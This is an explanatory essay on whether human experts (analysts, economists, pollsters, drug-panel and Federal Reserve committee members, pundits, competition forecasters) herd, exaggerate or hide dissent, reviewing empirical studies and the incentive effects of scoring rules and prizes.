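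An analyst could do this without meaning to mislead anyone. If she is overconfident, she will give her own information too much weight and believe the resulting forecast. Chen and Jiang tried to separate overconfidence from strategy by measuring each analyst's ability as how often her forecast fell on the same side of the consensus as actual earnings. Exaggeration does not affect this measure, because it moves a forecast further from the consensus without changing which side it is on.

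Chen and Jiang found that among analysts with similar past records, the abler ones exaggerated less. Overconfidence doesn't explain this difference if, as they reasoned, it comes from taking too much credit for past successes, because analysts with similar records should then be similarly overconfident. They think less able analysts have more reason to gamble on standing out, while abler ones expect longer careers and have more reputation to lose.

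Other patterns pointed to incentives. Analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast could bring their employer more trading commissions. They favoured good news more when their employer did investment banking work for the company. They were more cautious early in their careers, and shortly before a company announced its results, when people were more likely to remember a mistake. This evidence is not conclusive, because ability and past record overlap heavily and both have to be estimated from the same forecasts, but it is hard to see why overconfidence alone would make analysts exaggerate more about heavily traded stocks.

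### Recommendations to buy and sell

Analysts also advise clients whether to buy or sell a stock, and here the evidence points towards herding. Welch (2000) found that analysts were more likely to revise a recommendation towards the prevailing consensus than away from it, but he could not tell whether they were copying one another or responding to the same news.

Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, used share prices to test for herding. In their model, an analyst gains from a correct call and loses more from a wrong one, so she changes her recommendation only when her information is strong enough. If she also dislikes disagreeing with her colleagues, she will need stronger information to move away from the consensus than towards it. Investors who understand this should react more to moves away from the consensus.

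Suppose the consensus on a stock is "hold". One analyst upgrades it from "sell" to "hold", and another from "hold" to "buy". If analysts report only what they think, the share price should respond equally to the two upgrades. If they herd, it should respond more to the upgrade to "buy", and if they like to stand out, more to the upgrade to "hold".

Share prices responded more strongly when analysts changed their recommendations away from the consensus, so Jegadeesh and Kim concluded that analysts herd and that investors know it. The published study covered 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005, according to *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), an article from Emory University's business school, where Jegadeesh works. If investors allow for herding in this way, it need not push share prices far from what the stocks are worth.

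The conclusion depends on the assumption that share prices already reflect all public information, including other analysts' advice. An analyst may also move towards the consensus because she is slow to update and is acting on news that her colleagues have already passed on. Investors would be right to ignore her advice, even though it would be honest.

One possible reason analysts exaggerate their earnings forecasts but herd in their recommendations is that companies publish earnings every quarter, so an analyst with an unusual forecast can be shown to have been right. A "buy" recommendation has no date on which it proves right or wrong, so an analyst has less to gain from being the only one to make it. Recommendations also usually have only five grades, so an analyst who wants to differ slightly from her colleagues may be unable to.

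The studies also disagree about who herds. Jegadeesh and Kim found more herding at larger brokerages, where Clement and Tse had found bolder forecasts. Jegadeesh and Kim also report that Zitzewitz (2001), who allowed for shared information, found more exaggeration among less experienced analysts. That contradicts the early studies of distance and is hard to reconcile with Chen and Jiang's finding that analysts are more careful at the start of their careers. The theories allow for either result, since a newcomer may want to avoid embarrassment or to get noticed.

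### How an honest forecaster can fail the tests

Research on economists is no more consistent. Clements lists 20 studies of macroeconomic and business forecasters. Seven reported herding, ten reported anti-herding or deliberately extreme forecasts, two reported both and one found neither.

Clements argues that many of these studies may have mistaken ordinary error for strategy. Suppose most economists expect inflation of 2% next year. One economist, who never looks at anyone else's forecasts, has a slightly faulty model that gives 2.4%. Inflation will on average turn out closer to 2%, so her forecast will tend to be too high. The S test will count this as exaggeration because her forecast is above both the consensus and the outcome.

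Three months later, she forecasts the same year's inflation again. The error in her model has disappeared, and she now says 2%. In a second kind of test, based on revisions, a forecaster counts as herding if she tends to move towards the consensus after differing from it, as she has just done. The two tests have now given opposite results, and both are wrong, because she paid no attention to her colleagues.

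Clements uses the word "noise" for any part of a forecast that makes it less accurate. Its effect is easiest to see in a regression version of the S test, which relates a forecaster's error (the outcome minus her forecast) to the gap between her forecast and the previous consensus. In his basic model, the slope for a forecaster who ignores everyone else is

−(variance of the noise) / (variance of the gap)

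If noise accounts for a quarter of the variance of the gap, the slope is −0.25, and a researcher who doesn't allow for the noise will report anti-herding. Private information that a forecaster weighs correctly does not have this effect, because it moves her closer to the truth as well as away from the consensus.

Noise can come from many sources. Economists use different models and disagree about long-run growth. Some may misjudge how far to trust a piece of evidence. Others may think it worse to underestimate inflation than to overestimate it, and so forecast high on purpose.

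Slow information can also make forecasters appear to herd. An economist who has not updated her forecast for a while will tend to move towards the consensus when she does, because her colleagues have already accounted for the news. If official statistics are unreliable, every economist has an imperfect view of the economy, and the average of their forecasts contains information that each of them lacks. Each economist's later forecasts will then tend to move towards that average as she learns more, even if she never sees it.

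Researchers must also decide which consensus a forecaster could have known about. Clements shows that the revision test is badly misleading if researchers assume she knew the current consensus when she knew only the previous one. In his model without noise, her forecast differs from the current consensus only because of the error in her private signal. When the official figure comes out, it replaces that signal, and her next forecast drops the whole difference, so she appears to have herded completely.

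He then ran the tests on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using quarterly forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013. About 150 people had made enough forecasts for him to test each one separately. The revision test suggested that about 60% of the inflation forecasters herded, while the regression version of the S test suggested that about half of them anti-herded. So many people are unlikely to have been shading their forecasts both towards the consensus and away from it, but noise would produce both results. A third test, which noise does not distort, found signs of either behaviour in relatively few forecasters.

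This doesn't establish that the economists were reporting their beliefs. Clements's definition of noise includes giving one's own information too much weight, whether from overconfidence or a wish to be noticed. He argues that researchers can't use a high S to distinguish these from a faulty model. To do that, they need evidence about incentives, such as Chen and Jiang's finding on heavily traded stocks.

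Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) offered some evidence that economists move their forecasts away from the consensus to gain publicity. In their model, employers value accuracy but also the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong. Economists with identical information therefore spread out their forecasts, and those whose employers care most about publicity move furthest from the consensus. In a long-running survey of American economists, distance from the consensus varied between industries roughly as the model predicted. The study relied on this distance, so differences in information between industries could explain part of the pattern.

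### Currency forecasters

Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied Clements's approach to forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar. Their data run to the end of 2024, with the longest series starting in the mid-1990s. Most currencies have around 40 forecasters at a time, many of them at investment banks.

The revision test suggested herding in 86% of cases when each forecast was measured against the current consensus, and in 44% when it was measured against the previous consensus. A drop like this follows from Clements's argument. The lower figure is more credible because currency forecasters do not see the current consensus while preparing their own forecasts, but it may still include a good deal of noise.

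Using the regression version of the S test, Allayioti and Garratt found neither herding nor anti-herding in about half of all cases. Most of the rest showed anti-herding. Their discussion gives the split as 31% anti-herding and 18% herding, but their detailed results for each currency average about 50% and 2%. S was above one half for about 77% of forecasters, compared with the roughly 50% expected if forecasters reported honestly.

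Currency forecasts are likely to be noisy. Exchange rates are so hard to predict that, at horizons of up to six months, at least 95% of the forecasters had larger errors than someone who always predicted no change. If a forecaster has almost no useful private information, most of her disagreement with the consensus is error, and the S test will count it as exaggeration.

Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to noise and sincere disagreement. They also think some deliberate exaggeration is plausible, because a bank's currency strategist can attract clients with a distinctive view and gains little by agreeing with everyone else. A wide range of measures of uncertainty made little difference to the results, although theories of herding often predict that people will rely more on one another when they are uncertain.

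Part of the difficulty is that a single number reveals so little about how a forecaster arrived at it. Satopaa (2021) models an expert who tries to keep down both her own error and her distance from other experts, and gives the second aim a weight of r. If a is the precision of her private signal and b the precision of the public information, then in equilibrium the weight on her private signal is

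(1 − r)a / ((1 − r)a + b)

In the earlier example, the forecaster's public information points to growth of 2% and her private signal, which is equally reliable, points to 4%. If r is zero, she reports 3%. If r is one half, she herds and reports 2.67%. But an honest forecaster would also report 2.67% if her private signal were only half as reliable as the public information, so nobody could distinguish the two by their forecasts.

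It would help if each forecaster also stated how uncertain she was. If she did so honestly, a researcher who knew the quality of the public information could work out how reliable she thought her own signal was, and so how much weight it deserved. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* examines the case where experts report probabilities for the whole range of outcomes.

### How much should polls disagree?

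Researchers have a good estimate of how much honest polls should differ, which they lack for economists' forecasts. Suppose a state's voters are evenly divided between two candidates and a pollster interviews 800 of them at random. The standard error of each candidate's share is about 1.8 points. One candidate's gain is the other's loss, so the standard error of the lead is twice as large, about 3.5 points. Only about 52% of honest polls should come within 2.5 points of the true lead, and about 16% should miss it by more than 5 points. If a state has had dozens of polls and none is an outlier, the pollsters have probably made their results more alike.

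Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, made this argument shortly before the 2024 presidential election. He found that more than three quarters of roughly 250 recent polls in the seven most closely contested states showed the candidates within 2.5 points of each other. Even if all seven states had been exactly tied, he would have expected only a little over half of the polls to be that close. He suspected that some pollsters were adjusting unusual results or declining to publish them.

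The election results did not make the closeness of the polls any easier to explain by chance. Donald Trump won all seven states, by margins that ranged from just under 1 point in Wisconsin to about 5.5 points in Arizona. If the true lead in a state is 5.5 points, only about 19% of honest polls of 800 people should show a gap of 2.5 points or less. However, some voters may have changed their minds in the last few weeks, and the polls may have shared an error unrelated to herding, such as difficulty reaching certain voters.

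An innocent explanation is that pollsters give some respondents more weight than others, so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other respects. Some also weight by how people say they voted last time. This corrects for samples with too many of one party's past supporters, which removes much of the chance variation between polls.

The effect can be large. Suppose 80% of voters in a tied state also voted last time, half of them for each party, and 95% of these stay with the same party. The other 20% have no past vote and divide evenly. Once a pollster has fixed the proportions of the three groups, chance can affect only how many people in her sample have switched sides and how the new voters divide. The variance of the lead falls to

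(0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 1) / 800

where 0.19 and 1 are the variances for a past voter and a new voter. This gives a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 3.5. About 77% of honest polls would then come within 2.5 points of the true lead, which is close to what Silver counted.

In practice, weighting by past vote narrows the spread less than this, because people misremember how they voted and unequal weights add some error. Not every pollster uses the method, and some of the seven states were not tied. Silver's count is therefore still suspicious, but his benchmark was too strict for polls weighted this way.

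Weighting also makes herding harder to rule out. There are usually several defensible ways to weight a poll, and a pollster who dislikes her first result can try another. If she chose her method before she saw any answers, she is not herding, even if her polls closely resemble everyone else's. Someone who sees only the published figures cannot tell whether she chose it before or after. And if many pollsters base their weights on the last election and this year's voters are different, their polls will agree and all be wrong in the same direction.

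### What happens when forecasters can't see one another

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, took a more direct approach by controlling what forecasters could see. They worked with Estimize, a website founded in 2011 where anyone can forecast company earnings. About a third of the users they studied were financial analysts, and the rest included students and people from other industries. Before forecasting, a user could open a page that showed the current consensus and everyone else's forecasts.

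An example with three forecasters shows why Da and Huang expected this page to cause trouble. In an earlier draft, Da and Huang (2015) set out a model in which people forecast in turn, each with an independent and equally reliable private signal. The first person reports her signal. Suppose each later person reports a figure halfway between her own signal and the average of the forecasts so far. If the error in each signal has a variance of 1, the errors in the three forecasts have variances of 1, 0.50 and 0.41, so seeing earlier forecasts makes the second and third forecasters more accurate.

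The average, however, is less accurate. The variance of its error is 0.46, but would have been 0.33 if all three forecasters had reported their signals. The first signal influenced all three forecasts, so it makes up 62.5% of the average, while the third makes up only 17%. Most of any error in the first signal therefore remains in the average. The third forecast is now more accurate than the average of all three.

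Da and Huang first looked for this effect in the website's records from March 2012 to March 2015, which covered 2,516 users and 2,147 quarterly earnings announcements by 730 firms. The records also showed whether a user had spent more than five seconds on the page of other people's forecasts before making her own. Users who had seen the page gave less weight to their private information, and their forecasts were more accurate. But the consensus was less accurate when more of the forecasts came from users who had seen the page.

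That comparison could be misleading, because the users who chose to look may have been those with little information of their own. Estimize therefore let Da and Huang run an experiment in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, they hid the information from randomly chosen users and asked for a blind forecast. They matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by another user who could see the whole page. Users who could see the page relied less on their private information, and their individual forecasts were more accurate on average. But the average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the average of the matched ones.

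In the pilot, which covered 13 stocks, they also compared users' blind forecasts with their revised ones. After a user made a blind forecast, the page reappeared and she could revise her answer. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. If the two averages had been equally good, the blind one would have been more accurate for at least 10 of the 12 stocks without a tie only about 2% of the time. The Mendoza College of Business, where Da works, reports that the Estimize consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 64% of the time when users could not see other estimates, and 57% of the time when they could.

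The users had no obvious reason to shade their forecasts towards one another. Estimize awarded points for being more accurate than the Wall Street consensus, on a scale that encouraged bold forecasts, and kept the exact formula secret to make it hard to exploit. On average, users gave their own signals somewhat more weight than was best for accuracy. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from informational herding by people who were trying to be accurate and were succeeding. Da and Huang point out that overconfidence can limit this damage, as it can in a cascade.

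Some users had much more influence than others. Da and Huang ranked users' influence with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, counting each visit to another user's forecasts as a link. The most influential users were no more accurate than the rest, but people gave less weight to their own information when an influential user had already forecast. If influential users were more optimistic than the consensus while the company's share price was falling, the final consensus tended to be less accurate, because later forecasters did not correct the early mistake.

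The results persuaded Estimize to change its website. Since November 2015, users have had to forecast without seeing the current consensus. The consensus became more accurate over the following year, but the site was also gaining users, which may explain some of the improvement.

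## Do panel members and commentators hold back dissent?

Estimize could keep its users from following one another by hiding a web page, but committee members hear one another speak, and the public may later read what they said. Two American institutions changed these conditions abruptly, so researchers could compare experts' behavior before and after. In 2007 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped its advisers from hearing one another's votes before casting their own. In 1993 members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their private meetings.

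### Drug advisers who vote at the same time

The FDA asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult applications for new drugs. A panel usually spends a day on the evidence and then votes on questions such as whether the drug is safe enough to approve. Before August 2007, members voted aloud, one after another. At the 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on admitted they had hoped not to go first on such a difficult question. Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes afterwards.

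In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) compared 375 questions from before panels switched from sequential to simultaneous voting with 438 from after the switch, covering 10,466 votes. Panels were unanimous on 48% of the questions before the switch and 29% after it.

The later questions may have been harder, so Newham and Midjord built a model to separate herding from shared evidence. In the model, each member has a private signal and wants her vote to be right. Some members rely only on their own signal, while others also consider the votes cast before theirs. The simultaneous votes help show how often members would agree without following one another.

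They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of sequential votes were "herd votes", meaning the member would have voted the other way had she ignored the earlier votes. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes often agreed with a member's own signal or were too divided to change her vote. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to consider earlier votes (55% against 38%).

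Even a few herd votes can make a panel look more united than it is. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of panels facing an evenly balanced question, 9% of the panels were unanimous when members voted simultaneously and 25% when they voted sequentially.

Members in this model vote honestly, so one who changes her vote after hearing her colleagues has changed her mind, which is informational herding. But a member who still disagreed and didn't want to stand out would have cast the same vote. The study therefore shows that earlier votes influenced later ones, but not that members voted against their beliefs.

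Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, offer another explanation for the fall in unanimity. A member who will hear her colleagues' votes and reasons before she votes has less need to question them during the discussion. Once she has to vote without hearing those first, she should try harder to find out what her colleagues know, and a broader discussion may give the panel more to disagree about.

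They tested this on the transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. They measured the breadth of each discussion with software that places words with similar meanings close together, calculating how widely the words spoken at the meeting were spread. Discussions became broader after the change. Members also directed more of their questions to one another and shared the speaking time more equally. After controls for other differences between meetings, the chance of a unanimous vote fell from 45% to 32%, and the broader discussions accounted for just over half of the fall.

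Herding could still explain some of the fall. The part that Chan and Markou don't attribute to discussion is too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero, but it is nearly as large as the part they do. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan rejects the idea that members were swayed by one another's votes, but these estimates don't support so strong a conclusion.

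The order of the votes could help decide between the explanations. If members herd, those who vote later should be more likely to match the vote just before theirs, because they have heard more votes, whereas a narrow discussion should affect everyone equally. Newham and Midjord found that the chance of a match rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each later place in the voting order, but the increase was only marginally significant.

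*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that on a panel for heart and circulatory devices, members who voted later were more likely to be in the minority, the opposite of what herding would produce. However, the study left out unanimous votes, so it would have missed any case of complete herding. Members who spoke later were also more likely to be in the minority when the panel voted simultaneously, so the pattern may have more to do with who sat where than with voting order.

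The change may also have improved the panels' advice. Among drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of the 70 reviewed under the old system later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of the 145 reviewed under the new one. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence on warnings is stronger. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning, 14 of the 43 reviewed under the old system later received it, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under the new one. This difference remained significant after Chan and Markou allowed for the newer drugs' shorter time on the market.

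All the panels switched on the same day, so there was no control group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest around that time. Chan and Markou adjusted for this and got similar results using data from the three years on either side of the change. Another change in 2007 could still explain part of the difference.

### Central bankers who know the public will read their words

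The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. The seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional banks all join the discussion, but only 12 of the 19 vote at any one time.

Panel members' official votes conceal some disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. Voting members disagreed with his proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time in discussion, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. (Meade originally put the first figure at 28% and later corrected it, so older accounts exaggerate the gap.) Meade cites an even wider gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes and 9% of official decisions.

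This is direct evidence that experts tell their colleagues one thing and put another on the record. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because a member can vote for a policy she finds acceptable without claiming it is the best. Meade suggests that members may not have thought a small disagreement worth a formal dissent, or may have wanted to support the chairman, who has to defend the decision before Congress. They may also have thought a dissent would achieve little. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in policy has passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect.

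The discussions themselves became less private in 1993. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no other record was kept once the minutes were written. That October, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings.

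Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings before and after this discovery and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, used meetings between 1970 and 2008 to estimate the size of the change. They counted a member as disagreeing if she recommended an interest rate at least a quarter of a point away from the chair's. Disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by 2 to 4 points among regional presidents.

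A simple before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. The economy changed during these years, and members may have had less to disagree about. The disagreement may also have moved elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) argue in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* that if a committee has to publish its transcripts, members who want to look capable will meet privately beforehand.

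*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) accounted for the changing economy by comparing newer and more experienced members at the same meetings, where both faced the same conditions. Newer members had less established reputations and so more reason to worry about how they would look in the transcripts. The results were stronger when the study left out the governors, who could most easily meet the chairman in private, and covered only the regional presidents.

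After 1993, newcomers took less part in the debate over policy. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, the number of statements they made fell by about a third of the pre-1993 average, and the number of questions they asked fell by about half. They also kept to a narrower set of topics. Their chance of agreeing with Greenspan's proposal, estimated from the topics they raised, rose by about 3 percentage points relative to those colleagues.

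But newcomers also seem to have prepared better. In the earlier discussion of the economy, for which members write their remarks in advance, newcomers quoted about 50% more numbers relative to veterans and covered a wider range of topics. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up the topics they had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

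The evidence on influence has another possible explanation. Hansen and colleagues treated a member as influential if her topics resembled those other members discussed later. A newcomer who played safe by raising topics she expected everyone to discuss would also have looked influential.

The evidence that members dissented less is mixed too. Averaged over all members, the predicted chance of agreeing with Greenspan barely changed. Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison of newcomers and veterans to Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent and found no significant difference. The evidence that the policy debate became stiffer is clearer. Members spoke about 30% more words on average and asked about 29% fewer questions.

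Less disagreement could be an improvement. Regional presidents usually wanted higher interest rates than governors did, but the two groups moved closer together after 1993. Iaryczower and colleagues attribute this largely to members suppressing their usual leanings to look competent and unbiased. In their model, openness made recommendations more accurate overall, because gains in recessions outweighed losses in booms. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about what the right policy was and what each member knew.

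If a member with the same information would say different things depending on who would read her words, at least one version does not match her private belief. The Fed studies come closer than the FDA study to showing such a mismatch, but they do not prove it, because members who prepared more thoroughly may also have changed their minds.

### Pundits, newsletters and the press

Commentators don't usually meet or vote as panel members do, but they need an audience. Graham (1999) studied investment newsletters that advise subscribers how much of their money to keep in shares, and tested whether the newsletters followed the advice of Value Line, a prominent one. Newsletters were more likely to follow it if they had a strong reputation or little ability, or if different newsletters' information tended to agree. Graham's explanation for the effect of reputation is that a well-regarded adviser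 has more to lose by being wrong alone.

In the early studies of stock analysts, by contrast, those with the least established careers stayed closest to the consensus. Both results concern published advice. Graham didn't know what the newsletter writers privately thought, and a writer with little ability may follow Value Line because she trusts it more than her own judgment.

Bold commentators may get more media attention. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts. The experts the media consulted most often tended to be less accurate and more overconfident. Tetlock had promised all the experts anonymity, so they had little to gain by showing off, and the famous ones were probably giving their real opinions. This suggests that journalists seek out people who are sincerely overconfident, but the correlation could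 also arise because being in demand makes experts overconfident.

Smith and Wooten (2013) estimated how much sounding confident helped sports pundits gain followers on Twitter. They collected predictions about the 2012 baseball playoffs and the 2013 Super Bowl, and scored each pundit's confidence by the strength of the words used. They estimated that a professional who predicted every baseball game correctly would gain about 3% more followers, while one who sounded as confident as possible would gain about 17%. This may overstate the effect of confidence, because confident pundits may attract followers for other reasons, such as being funnier. A pundit can also sound confident while predicting what everyone else predicts, so pressure to sound bold can exist alongside pressure to agree with the consensus.

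Reporters have a more immediate reason to write what other reporters write. *The Boys on the Bus* (Crouse, 1973), an account of the press during the 1972 presidential campaign, describes newspaper reporters asking the Associated Press's correspondent how he planned to open his story. Their editors would see his version first and would ask why theirs differed. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it shows how a reporter could be pushed into writing something other than what she thought most important.

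Bennett (1990) proposed that journalists also tie the range of views in the news to the range of views within government. He found that critical opinions in the *New York Times*'s coverage of US policy towards Nicaragua in the 1980s became scarcer when opposition in Congress faded. It is unclear from the articles whether reporters kept doubts to themselves or considered a policy less newsworthy once nobody in power was fighting it.

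### Silence and false agreement

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, and "knowledge falsification" when they misrepresent what they believe to be true. The second is closer to an expert's problem. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that a society where many people hide their views can look stable until it suddenly changes, because nobody knows how many others are pretending.

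A small example in the style of Kuran's shows why. Suppose all ten members of a panel privately doubt a policy. One will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak once two people have spoken. The fourth needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first member speaks and nobody joins her, so the panel appears to support the policy by nine to one. Now suppose the second member becomes slightly braver and needs only one person to have spoken. She joins the first, which brings in the third, then the fourth, and eventually all ten, even though their beliefs about the policy haven't changed.

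Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. His explanation is hard to test, because people who were hiding their views had reason to hide them from researchers too, and after a revolution many have reason to claim they had always supported it.

Noelle-Neumann (1974) described a related process, the spiral of silence. People who think they are in the minority become less willing to speak, which makes their side look smaller and discourages others who agree with them. Even if nobody says anything false, anyone who judges opinion by public statements will overestimate the size of the majority.

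On average, people appear to be only slightly more willing to express an opinion when they think others share it. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan (1997) combined the available surveys and found a correlation of about 0.05 between perceived agreement and willingness to speak. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) found a correlation of 0.10 across 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. If half of all people thought they were in the majority and half were willing to speak, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who thought they were in the majority would speak, compared with 45% of the rest.

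These studies mostly concern the general public, and in many of them participants said what they would do in an imagined conversation. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. Experts also tend to face the same colleagues repeatedly, so the overall average may understate the effect on a standing committee.

### Comparing named and anonymous answers

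The most direct test would ask similar experts the same question and randomly assign them to answer by name or anonymously. Few studies have done this, and forecasting research has mostly had to compare different surveys. Lamont found that economists' forecasts became more extreme as they grew older, using a survey that published their names. Stark (1997) looked for the same pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps individual forecasts anonymous, and did not find it. One would expect this difference if economists exaggerate to build a reputation, but the two surveys also had different participants.

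Medical journals usually keep reviewers' names from authors, but some have run experiments in which reviewers are named. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) randomly chose some reviewers and asked them to reveal their names to the authors. This had no significant effect on the quality of their reviews or on whether they recommended publication, but 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would remain anonymous. Walsh and colleagues (2000) ran a similar trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, among reviewers who had agreed to sign if asked. Those who signed wrote more polite and somewhat better reviews, and were more likely to recommend publication. Attaching names to opinions can therefore change who gives them and how favourable they are, although these reviewers were worried about offending the authors rather than about disagreeing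 with colleagues.

Researchers have also asked experts anonymously whether they hold back. Clark and colleagues (2024) surveyed 470 psychology professors in the United States about ten controversial claims, including one that gender biases are not the most important reasons why women are under-represented in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. On every claim, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Those more confident that the claims were true reported censoring themselves more, so someone who judged the field by its public discussion would underestimate how many psychologists believed them. This evidence of a gap between private and public views relies on the professors' own accounts of their silence. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, so job security alone does not seem to make experts willing to speak.

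## Do rewards for accuracy keep forecasts honest?

A proper scoring rule gives an expert a reason to report her private belief on a question whose answer will eventually be known, but only if the organiser pays her for her own score and she cares about nothing else. Competitions usually rank forecasters by score and reward only those at the top. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that one large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and costs less to administer. In the comments on *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020), a representative of the forecasting site Metaculus said that paying everyone in proportion to accuracy is effectively betting, which brings legal problems.

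### How a prize distorts reports

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening and knows that her only rival will report 70%. Whoever has the better Brier score wins the prize. If she reports 60%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 40% chance. If she reports anything above 70%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a 60% chance.

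Exaggerating to just over 70% raises the forecaster's expected Brier loss by only about 0.01, but it raises her chance of winning by 0.2. Even if the organiser paid her for her score and added a bonus for winning, she would exaggerate for any bonus worth more than about 0.05 (0.01 divided by 0.2) on the same scale as the score.

Suppose two forecasters believe an event is 60% and 70% likely, and a prize goes to the one whose report is closer to the outcome. The higher report wins if the event happens, so each has a reason to report a higher number than the other until both report 100%. They then tie, and each has an even chance of the prize if the organiser tosses a coin. Neither gains by lowering their report, because the lower report would win only if the event didn't happen, which both think is less likely than not. The organiser therefore receives two forecasts of 100%, although neither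 forecaster believes the event is certain.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their scores and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. They also showed how a decision maker could adjust for this exaggeration. But if two forecasters whose private probabilities are 60% and 70% both report 100%, no adjustment could recover those probabilities from the reports.

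In a forecasting contest, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning if she is honest. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*. An event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win.

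Some competitors plan around their rivals. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

### When exaggeration improves the average

Competition has a similar effect on forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) consider a contest with a very large number of forecasters, in which those closest to the outcome share the prize. All the forecasters have the same public information, and each also has a private signal. Their forecasts cluster around the figure suggested by the public information, so a winner shares the prize with many others if growth is near that figure and with fewer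 if it is further away.

She therefore moves her forecast further from the public figure than she honestly should. A small move barely reduces her chance of being right, because that chance is nearly flat around her best guess, but it noticeably reduces the number of people she expects to share with. If t is the precision of her private signal and v the precision of the public information, the weight on her signal is

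honest forecast: t / (t + v)

contest equilibrium: (√(t² + 4tv) − t) / 2v

When public information and the forecaster's private signal are equally precise, the weight on her signal rises from 0.50 to 0.62. In the earlier growth example, with a public figure of 2% and a signal of 4%, she forecasts 3.24% instead of 3%. Without public information, her rivals would have nothing to cluster around, and honest forecasting would be an equilibrium.

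This exaggeration can help anyone who averages the forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) showed that, in a similar contest, the average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. An average of honest forecasts gives the public figure too much weight, as in the growth example. Competitors give it less weight, so the average contains more of their private information.

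Suppose the errors in the public figure and in each private signal have a variance of 1. With Ottaviani and Sørensen's weights, competition raises a typical forecaster's squared error from 0.50 to 0.53 but lowers the squared error of a very large group's average from 0.25 to 0.15. The reverse happened when Estimize users saw one another's forecasts, as individual forecasts became more accurate and their average became less accurate.

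Witkowski and colleagues reply that simple averaging is not the best way to combine forecasts. More sophisticated methods, such as pushing an average probability further from 50%, consistently do better in practice and can make use of honest reports. Exaggeration can also destroy information when the question is yes-or-no, because people who believe 60% and people who believe 95% may all report 100% and become indistinguishable.

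### Do more questions restore honesty?

Longer competitions may reduce the incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster who exaggerates on every question will usually end up with a worse total. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) tested this with simulations in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. In a tournament with five questions about quantities and 30 other players, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she reported them. She could raise this to 17.3% by distorting two of her five forecasts. After about ten questions, she had much less to gain from distorting any one of them.

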